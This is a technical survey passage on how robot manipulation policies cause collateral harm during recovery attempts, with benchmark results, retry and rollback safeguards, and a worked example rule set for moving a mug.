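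Even limits set well above mere contact can be too strict for some tasks. On one of SafeVLA-Bench's kitchen tasks, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task can be done without breaking the rule or whether the rule should be relaxed.

There are also good reasons to record every contact. Sometimes the contact itself is the harm, as in one ManiGuard family where the robot must clean a container before food goes in and never touch the food. In other cases, whether a contact causes harm is partly luck. By the tipping calculation in the previous section, a push that slides a glass would knock it over if the fingers were a few centimeters higher. Contacts also happen much more often than breakages, so a tester can notice a dangerous habit before anything breaks.

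In one recovery from the earlier test record, the robot pushed the mug against the glass, which moved 3 cm back but stayed upright. The table applies each definition to that event.

| Definition | Is it a violation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact with an object outside the task | Yes | The mug touched the glass while the robot was pushing it |
| Fan and colleagues (SafeVLA-Bench) | Yes | The glass moved more than 5 mm |
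| Li and colleagues (RoboPRO) | Yes | The glass moved more than 1 cm |
| Rasouli and colleagues (BEHAVIOR) | No | The limit is 10 cm, and it covers only objects in the task's definition |
| Peng and colleagues (ManiGuard's tableware tasks) | No | The glass neither fell nor toppled |
| Balaji and colleagues (OopsieVerse) | Not if the push was gentle | The load stayed below what the glass can withstand |

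The argument for necessary contact is convincing about harm, but whether an approval covers that contact is a separate question. A robot that gently moves a bowl aside has done no damage, yet the person who approved the plan may have had a reason for leaving the bowl there. The test record lists the objects touched and the end state, so the tester can count harm from the end state and compare the objects touched with those the approval permits.

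### Using the measurements in training

Most of the training methods described earlier had no term for harm to other objects. Two of the benchmark teams tested the effect of adding one. Balaji and colleagues subtracted simulated damage from the reward, much like the penalty $\lambda$ in the mug example. Safe completion rose from 20% to 100% for a policy that moved a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% for one that put a cereal box on a shelf.

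They also removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95, trained policies in simulation on the rest, and ran them on a real arm. Over 20 trials of shelving and pouring, these policies completed the task safely 65% of the time, compared with 5% for policies trained on demonstrations from operators who had seen no damage display. Overall completion rates were similar, at 75% and 70%. The sample is small, and people judged the damage by eye, but a difference of 12 trials in 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

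Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on 607 pairs of successful rollouts. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same starting state, and training made the safe one more likely. The share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This is the kind of evidence that was missing for harm labels, although the labels applied to whole rollouts and not specifically to recoveries.

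However, policies trained on ManiGuard's filtered demonstrations, all of which had passed every safety check, still broke rules in 6% to 21% of their successes. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't reliably help. On the cabinet tasks, safe success stayed near zero whether π0.5 had 8 or 40 demonstrations per task. Peng and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need recordings of near-failures and recoveries.

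An approver also cannot rely on adding the rule to the instruction. When Peng and colleagues trained policies with the rule stated in words, safety improved by 11 to 13 percentage points on the jar tasks but worsened for two of three policies on the stacking tasks. In SafeStage, where the policies had no such training, describing the specific precaution in the prompt lowered safe success from 9.8% to 5.9%.

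### Harm before and after the first failure

To judge recoveries, an approver needs to know how much of the harm happens after something has already gone wrong. None of the six papers separates this in its main results, so the published rates don't measure how dangerous recoveries are. Peng and colleagues divide harm by rule and by whether the task succeeded, and Fan and colleagues also divide it by severity and duration. Balaji and colleagues report it by task, Rasouli and colleagues by whether the object was a target, and Li and colleagues by whether the robot hit furniture or a loose object. The breakdown by Luo and colleagues comes closest, because it distinguishes hazards before, during and after the manipulation. But these are stages of the task, so a bottle that falls on the first reach can be counted in the same stage as one that falls on the fourth.

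The closest available evidence is that failed rollouts contain more harm than successful ones. In SafeVLA-Bench, 58% of failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of successes, partly because failures are concentrated in the kitchen tasks, where violations are common anyway. ManiGuard found the same pattern within a single policy, π0.5, which broke a rule in about 23% of its failures and 6% of its successes. π0.5 succeeded in 31.8% of rollouts and succeeded safely in 29.8%, so successes account for only 2 percentage points of its 17.5% violation rate. In RoboPRO's multi-step tasks, π0.5 collided and failed in 23% of runs, and collided and succeeded in 9%.

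Three processes could produce this pattern. The robot may fail and then cause harm while trying again. It may knock over the object it was supposed to pick up, in which case the harm causes the failure. Failed runs also tend to last until the time limit, which leaves more time for accidents. The published totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Recordings of the rollouts could probably show whether recovery attempts cause harm more often than first attempts. ManiGuard's software stores the step at which a rule was broken, and Fan and colleagues can also trace a violation to its step. If a tester marks the first failure in each rollout, they can assign every later violation to the attempt during which it happened. The tester should then calculate $q_1$, the share of first attempts that cause harm, and $q_r$, the share of recovery attempts that do. If $q_r$ is clearly larger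 than $q_1$, recoveries are more dangerous than first attempts, which an overall violation rate would not reveal.

### How harm adds up over attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and, independently, causes harm with probability $q$. The robot stops after its first success or after $k$ attempts, and harm alone doesn't stop it. The first $j$ attempts all fail without harm with probability $[(1-p)(1-q)]^j$, so the chance that harm occurs at some point in the task is

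$$P_{\text{harm}} = q \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big[(1-p)(1-q)\big]^j.$$

The table uses a 2% chance of harm per attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Success if $p = 0.5$ | Harm if $p = 0.5$ | Success if $p = 0.1$ | Harm if $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 3.0% | 19% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 88% | 3.5% | 27% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 3.8% | 41% | 7.9% |

When a robot can make up to five attempts at each task, harm occurs in 3.8% of tasks if half of all attempts succeed, and in 7.9% if one in ten does. Each attempt is equally likely to cause harm in both cases, but the weaker policy makes more attempts. A count of unsafe successes leaves out most of the weaker policy's harm, because about 5.7 of the 7.9 percentage points come from tasks that the robot never completes.

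The real figures could be worse, because a policy that repeats the same push may move the glass closer to the edge, making each attempt more likely to cause harm than the last.

An overall rate also isn't enough for an approver to decide whether to permit retries. For example, the policy with $p = 0.5$ causes harm in 3.8% of tasks. That total would result if every attempt had a 2% chance of harm, if the first attempt had a 3.8% chance and retries were harmless, or if the first attempt were harmless and every retry had a 4.2% chance. Forbidding retries would prevent no harm in the second case and all of it in the third.

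Measuring $q_r$ takes many recoveries. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 independent recoveries without harm still allow a true rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The home robot in the earlier example makes 30 grasps a day and misses three. If it tries once more after each miss and 3% of those recoveries cause harm, it will damage something about every 11 days on average. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent recoveries without harm.

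Simulation makes that number practical, but the results may not carry over to a real robot. Peng and colleagues ran three policies in matching simulated and real scenes, with 30 rollouts in each of 12 conditions. Safe success in simulation correlated strongly with safe success on the real arm (0.88), but the correlation for violation rates was only 0.09. Simulated restarts can therefore show which harmful recoveries a policy is capable of, but a tester still has to use the real robot, with expendable objects, to estimate how often they happen.

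## Limiting recoveries while the robot works

Tests can reveal a dangerous recovery, but they can't show that a policy has no others. Developers therefore add software that monitors the robot and intervenes after a failure or just before one. The mildest kind only counts attempts. More intrusive kinds require the next attempt to be different, move the arm back, plan the whole recovery before the arm moves, or stop and ask a person. Because none of the systems in this section changes the policy's parameters, a developer can add them after testing the policy, although the combination then needs its own test.

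### Capping the number of attempts

A retry budget works only if software can detect a failed attempt. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub, 2026) describes a mobile robot whose software monitors the effort of the gripper's motor and how far the fingers have closed. It labels each attempt as a success, an empty grasp, a slip, a weak grasp, a stall or a timeout. The robot retries automatically only after an empty grasp, and only once. If the second grasp is also empty, it asks the user what to do. It normally ends the attempt after a slip, a weak grasp, a stall or a timeout.

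This limit is sensible because an empty grasp usually leaves the object where it was. After a slip, the object has fallen or shifted, and during a stall, the arm may be pressing against something.

The evidence that the retry itself helps is weak. In ten trials with similar-looking objects, the robot succeeded nine times without the retry and ten times with it. The more reliable benefit is that every run ends after at most two attempts.

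The monitor's errors are a bigger concern. In controlled tests, it detected 43 of 50 empty grasps and wrongly flagged 5 of 50 good grasps as empty. If the robot misses one grasp in ten, then in 100 grasps the monitor would trigger about nine retries after real misses and nine after good grasps. A retry normally begins with opening the gripper, so about half of the retries would release an object the robot had already picked up.

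A site can choose the size of the budget from its own tests. With $h_j$ again as the success rate of attempt $j$ after earlier failures, let $q_j$ be the chance that the attempt causes harm and $C$ the cost of that harm, measured in completed tasks. Another attempt is worth making if

$$h_j > C\, q_j.$$

In the earlier example of declining success, $h_j$ was 40%, 13% and 3% for the first three attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of causing harm, and that harm would cancel the value of five completed tasks, the threshold is 10% and the robot should stop after two attempts. If the harm would cancel the value of 20 tasks, the threshold is 40% and even the first attempt only breaks even.

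Instead of setting a maximum number of attempts, a developer could prompt the supervising model to continue while any safe strategy remains. This gives up fewer successes, because the robot doesn't stop right before an attempt that would have worked. But a language model can nearly always suggest something else to try, so the run may not end until time runs out. If the model suggests mild strategies first, the later ones will also differ more from what the approver pictured.

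Such a prompt also depends on the model's judgment of what is safe. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten general-purpose models could predict if a planned motion would cause a hazard. Each of the 300 questions included camera views, the robot's state and a planned motion of about one second. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. With richer inputs and an example of each category, the best result rose to 81.0%. The questions used raw motor commands, and models may be better at judging a strategy described in words. Even so, a prompt like this should supplement a fixed limit rather than replace it.

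### Requiring a different attempt

A cap doesn't prevent the robot from spending its whole budget on the same motion, and the repetition loops in the SO-101 tests suggest that many policies would. The controller can check for this. If $g_j$ is the point where the gripper will close on attempt $j$, measured from the object, the controller can reject the attempt when

$$\lVert g_j - g_{j-1} \rVert < \delta,$$

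with $\delta$ at perhaps one centimeter. Measuring from the object matters because a mug that has slid 3 cm requires a new arm motion, but the robot may still be about to grip it in the same bad place.

Many VLAs generate motion with some randomness, so the controller can often get a different motion by rerunning the policy on the same images. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with π0, using software that predicts hazards and triggers a new motion from the current position. The share of runs in which the robot dropped, toppled or disturbed an object fell from 30.2% to 13.5%. Hazards to the robot's body, such as collisions and stuck arms, fell only from 20.8% to 16.6%. Once an arm is wedged against something, a new motion from the same position often can't free it.

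*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboHarness-Zero, a system that intervenes in stages. The vision-language model GPT-6 Astra supervises a VLA on simulated household tasks and normally checks progress every eight seconds. If the current step has stalled, the supervisor rewords the instruction. In one case it replaced a request for a suitable peeling tool with a request for the green-handled peeler. After two verified physical failures on the same step, such as two missed grasps, the supervisor may take over the arm for a limited time, using code it writes on the spot. A drop, an unsafe motion or a grip on the wrong object can justify an earlier takeover. Rewording doesn't reset the failure count, and it can't lead to a takeover on its own.

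Over 200 scenes, success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. The system completed 37 tasks that the VLA alone had failed, but it failed 11 that the VLA alone had completed. The supervising model took over the arm in nine of those 11 failures and in 15 of the 37 gains. These counts suggest that a takeover often fails to help, but they don't show that takeovers caused the failures, because takeovers usually follow trouble. In separate runs with another supervising model, 22 of 35 failed skill attempts still didn't reach their goal after an intervention. A takeover also weakens the approval, because nobody has tested the new code or the motion it produces.

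Requiring a change can make a policy's recoveries rougher. In the earlier example of 100 missed grasps, the policy usually repeated the grasp. If the controller prevents this and the policy chooses among its other recoveries in the same proportions as before, half of its attempts will be drags and pushes. The rule should therefore specify which changes the robot may make, such as gripping slightly further forward.

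### Moving the arm back

SafeLoop normally responds to a predicted hazard with a rollback. Its predictor uses the last three camera frames, the robot's state and the motion the robot is about to make. It estimates the probability of a hazard in the near future and the time until it happens, separately for the robot's body and for objects. About once a second, a small decision network uses these estimates to choose whether to do nothing, save the arm's position as a waypoint, or order a rollback.

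In a rollback, the arm follows a collision-checked path to the saved waypoint with the lowest predicted risk, and the policy continues from there. If the software finds no valid path, the arm doesn't roll back. Lou and colleagues call a waypoint safe if its predicted risk was below a threshold, which doesn't prove that the position is safe.

With rollback, body hazards fell from 20.8% to 5.2% of π0's simulated runs, and object hazards fell from 30.2% to 6.8%. The success rate stayed at about 59%. The advantage of moving back over generating a new motion on the spot was largest for body hazards. On two real arms, hazards fell by about 78% across three tasks.

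When the robot stopped at every predicted hazard instead of rolling back, it almost never completed a task. The predictor must therefore have raised an alarm in nearly every run that would otherwise have succeeded. At most about half of all runs contained a hazard, so many of the alarms were probably false. A false alarm delays the task by a few seconds if it triggers a rollback, but ends the task if it triggers a stop.

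Shan and colleagues check each action chunk before the robot executes it. Their policy's video model generates an image of the likely outcome, and a small network scores the risk. If the score is too high, the robot skips the chunk and moves back toward the position where the last accepted chunk began. In simulation, this return takes at most 16 small steps, which limits each joint's turn to about 18°, and the gripper keeps its position throughout. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

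In 400 simulated trials, the check reduced the share with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. On a real arm, in situations staged to make an accident likely, hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. The check had little effect on task success in ordinary use. Over 200 real trials, the robot succeeded 151 times without it and 148 times with it. Rejecting the same share of chunks at random barely reduced hazards, so most of the benefit came from which chunks the check rejected.

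Rollback doesn't restore the objects, so the policy may fail in the same way again. SafeLoop limits such cycles with a rollback budget and a waiting time between rollbacks. WAtcher stops the robot only after a run of consecutive rejections, so if every third chunk passes the check, the robot could go back and forth until time runs out.

### Moving back with something in the gripper

Moving back can cause harm if the robot is holding an object. Suppose the robot has lifted the mug by its rim when a monitor triggers a rollback to a waypoint before the grasp, where the gripper was open. If the software restores the gripper's position along with the arm's, the fingers open in mid-air and the mug falls. If the gripper stays closed, the mug moves with it and takes up space that was empty when the arm passed through earlier. A path check that covers only the arm wouldn't detect that the mug is about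 to hit the glass.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts where the robot opens its gripper after a failed recovery. After a failure such as a dropped object, the system pauses the VLA and runs a recovery skill. The robot locates the object again, grasps it, lifts it and checks the gripper's width to confirm that it is holding something. It then carries the object close to its destination and checks again. If the retrieval or the second check fails, the arm returns to its position just before the grasp and opens the gripper only on arrival. If the system has no record of that position, the arm returns to where it was before the failure.

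This avoids letting go at an arbitrary point along the way. A pre-grasp position is also usually close to where the object stood, so anything still caught between the fingers doesn't fall far. The position before the failure is riskier, because the arm may have been high above the table. The impact energy is $mgh$, so a mug that falls 20 cm hits the table with ten times the energy of one that falls 2 cm. A safer rule would have the robot lower the hand and check that the spot below is clear before it opens the gripper.

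CarryOn also includes the held object in its collision check. For each step $k$ of a planned motion, the software predicts the distance $d_{a,k}$ to the nearest obstacle, where $a$ stands for either the gripper or the object in it. The robot executes only the steps before the first one at which

$$d_{a,k} \le \delta_a$$

for either of them, with $\delta_a$ as the minimum distance. If even the first step is too close, the robot retreats a short way up and away from the obstacle. This check reduced safety violations from 52.6% to 6.1% of simulated episodes with a version of π0.5 that already had training on 19,664 safe demonstrations. The system has to treat the target and the destination as permitted contacts, and it identifies them with a vision-language model and image segmentation. If it mistakes the glass for the mug, the glass loses its protection.

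### Planning the recovery before moving

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, let the software work out the recovery while the arm stands still. Their method, CoRe, works as follows:

1. A detector compares the policy's internal activity with recordings of successful runs, and triggers a recovery after three unusual readings in a row.
2. The software searches the record of the current run for the latest point from which the robot can resume without losing completed steps.
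3. Starting there, the policy predicts its next motion. The software edits the camera images to show the arm where that motion would take it, and the policy predicts again from the edited images.
4. This imagined run ends when the gripper gets close to an object, because the software can't calculate what happens on contact. The last position before that becomes the arm's target.
5. If objects have moved, the software looks for the smallest set that the robot has to put back for the policy to follow nearly the same path.
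6. The robot moves those objects, then the arm, and the policy resumes.

The researchers disturbed a real robot in 100 episodes and repeated each one with CoRe. The number of episodes that ended in a collision or an emergency stop fell from 21 without CoRe to 5 with it. In one of those 5, the disturbance itself drove the arm into other objects. Successes rose from 21 to 90.

However, 60 of the 100 disturbances were new instructions given mid-task. Only 40 were physical: 20 jolts to the arm and 20 cases where a person moved the objects. None of the tests deliberately began with a failure that the policy had caused itself. The baseline policy also carried on with an outdated plan, so a detector that only froze the arm might have prevented many of the same collisions.

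In a simulated test where every version used the same detector, the success rate was 88.5% for resetting the whole episode, 89.6% for returning to the last good moment, and 90.7% for CoRe. The planning helped mainly by reducing the number of objects the robot moved, to 0.67 per episode from 1.18 with the full reset.

The delay is noticeable. A typical recovery took 9.7 seconds of planning and 8.8 seconds of motion. Each object the robot had to put back added about 47 seconds, including perception and planning. Someone may reach onto the table during the wait, and the finished plan would not account for the hand.

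CoRe may also move objects that the instruction doesn't name. It always puts back a displaced object that is within 8 cm of anything relevant to the task. In the mug example, the glass stands 6 cm behind the mug. If something had shifted the glass 4 cm to one side, the robot would probably pick it up and move it back, which the sample approval forbids. But unlike a policy's improvised recoveries, this plan exists before the arm moves. During planning, the controller could compare the list of objects with the approval and, if the glass was on the list, ask a person.

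### Asking a person

Each of these limits eventually leaves the robot with no permitted action, because it has used up its budget, the monitor has rejected three motions in a row, or the software can't find a clear path. CoRe retries a failed placement once and then reports that it needs help. In *Recova*, the robot asks a person for a demonstration. Such requests should become rarer as the robot learns, but the approver hasn't seen the new skills.

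There is less evidence for this step than for the others. Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub treat asking the user a question as a safe way to end a run, and Zhang and colleagues treat requesting intervention the same way. Neither group measured how long people took to respond or how often their answers solved the problem. A useful study would record both, as well as how often people approved a motion that then caused harm.

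A robot may ask for help too late or not at all. The grasping robot's monitor failed to recognize seven of 50 empty grasps, and a robot that mistakes an empty grasp for a success won't ask for help. If an arm stops to ask while it is pressing against the screwed-down napkin holder in the earlier example, it keeps pressing, possibly with 100 newtons, until somebody answers. The robot should therefore relax the arm or back off slightly when it stops. If it is holding something and nobody answers within a set time, it should put the object down in a place named in the approval.

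### A rule set for the mug

These rules add the limits from this section to the sample approval for the mug.

1. After a missed grasp, lower the hand to the height of the grasp before opening it. If the monitor is wrong and the mug is in the gripper, the mug ends up standing on the table.
2. Close the gripper at least 1 cm from the previous grasp, measured from the mug, using only the permitted retry or nudge.
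3. Stop at the approval's limits: too close to the glass, too close to the table's edge, a fallen mug, or three attempts used.
4. After a stop, move an empty hand back along a path that the software has checked. If the hand holds the mug, keep the gripper closed and the arm still, without pressing on anything.
5. Ask a person. If the software has planned a recovery, show which objects it would move.

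Without running the robot again, a developer can estimate how many successful recoveries the stopping rules would prevent. Suppose the policy makes 100 runs without limits, each starting from a first miss, and gets the mug onto the shelf in 81 of them. In eight runs it knocks the glass over or damages the mug. The developer then marks in each recording where a rule would first have stopped the robot. The table shows invented results.

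| Reason for the stop | Runs stopped | Would have succeeded | Would have caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to the glass | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Too close to the table's edge | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Mug has fallen over | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three attempts used | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 19 | 7 |

The rules prevent seven of the eight harmful runs, but also 19 of the 81 successes. In the eighth harmful run, the gripper chips the mug during a permitted retry. If the robot misses one grasp in ten, the rules prevent about two successes per 100 grasps.

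The limit on attempts loses few successes because most of the runs it stops would have failed anyway. The edge rule has the worst trade-off, losing four successes for each harmful run it prevents. The developer could replay the recordings with a margin of 10 cm instead of 15 to see whether it prevents the same accidents. The rule for a fallen mug prevented no harmful runs here, but four runs are far too few to justify dropping it. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, a planned grasp picked up upright mugs in 98% to 100% of trials and tipped ones in only 64%, so a robot that tries to pick up a fallen mug will often fail again.

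A stopped run can still succeed if someone helps. If nobody is home to resolve the 38 stops, the total stays at 62 successes. If people resolve half of them, it returns to 81, and if they resolve nine in ten, it rises to about 96. The home robot that misses three grasps a day would ask just over one question a day.

Recordings can't show the cost of rules that change the motion, such as the different grip or the lowered hand, because the robot would have done something else from that point on. The developer has to run the policy with and without the rule from the same starting states, and count lost and rescued tasks separately. Shen and colleagues use this method. If the policy alone succeeds at a rate $b$, and the added software keeps a share $r$ of those successes and rescues a share $s$ of the failures, the new success rate is

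$$S = br + (1-b)s.$$

RoboHarness-Zero kept 90.4% of the successes and rescued 43.5% of the failures, a clear gain for a policy that succeeded 57.5% of the time. If a policy already succeeded 90% of the time, the same rates would lower its success to about 86%.
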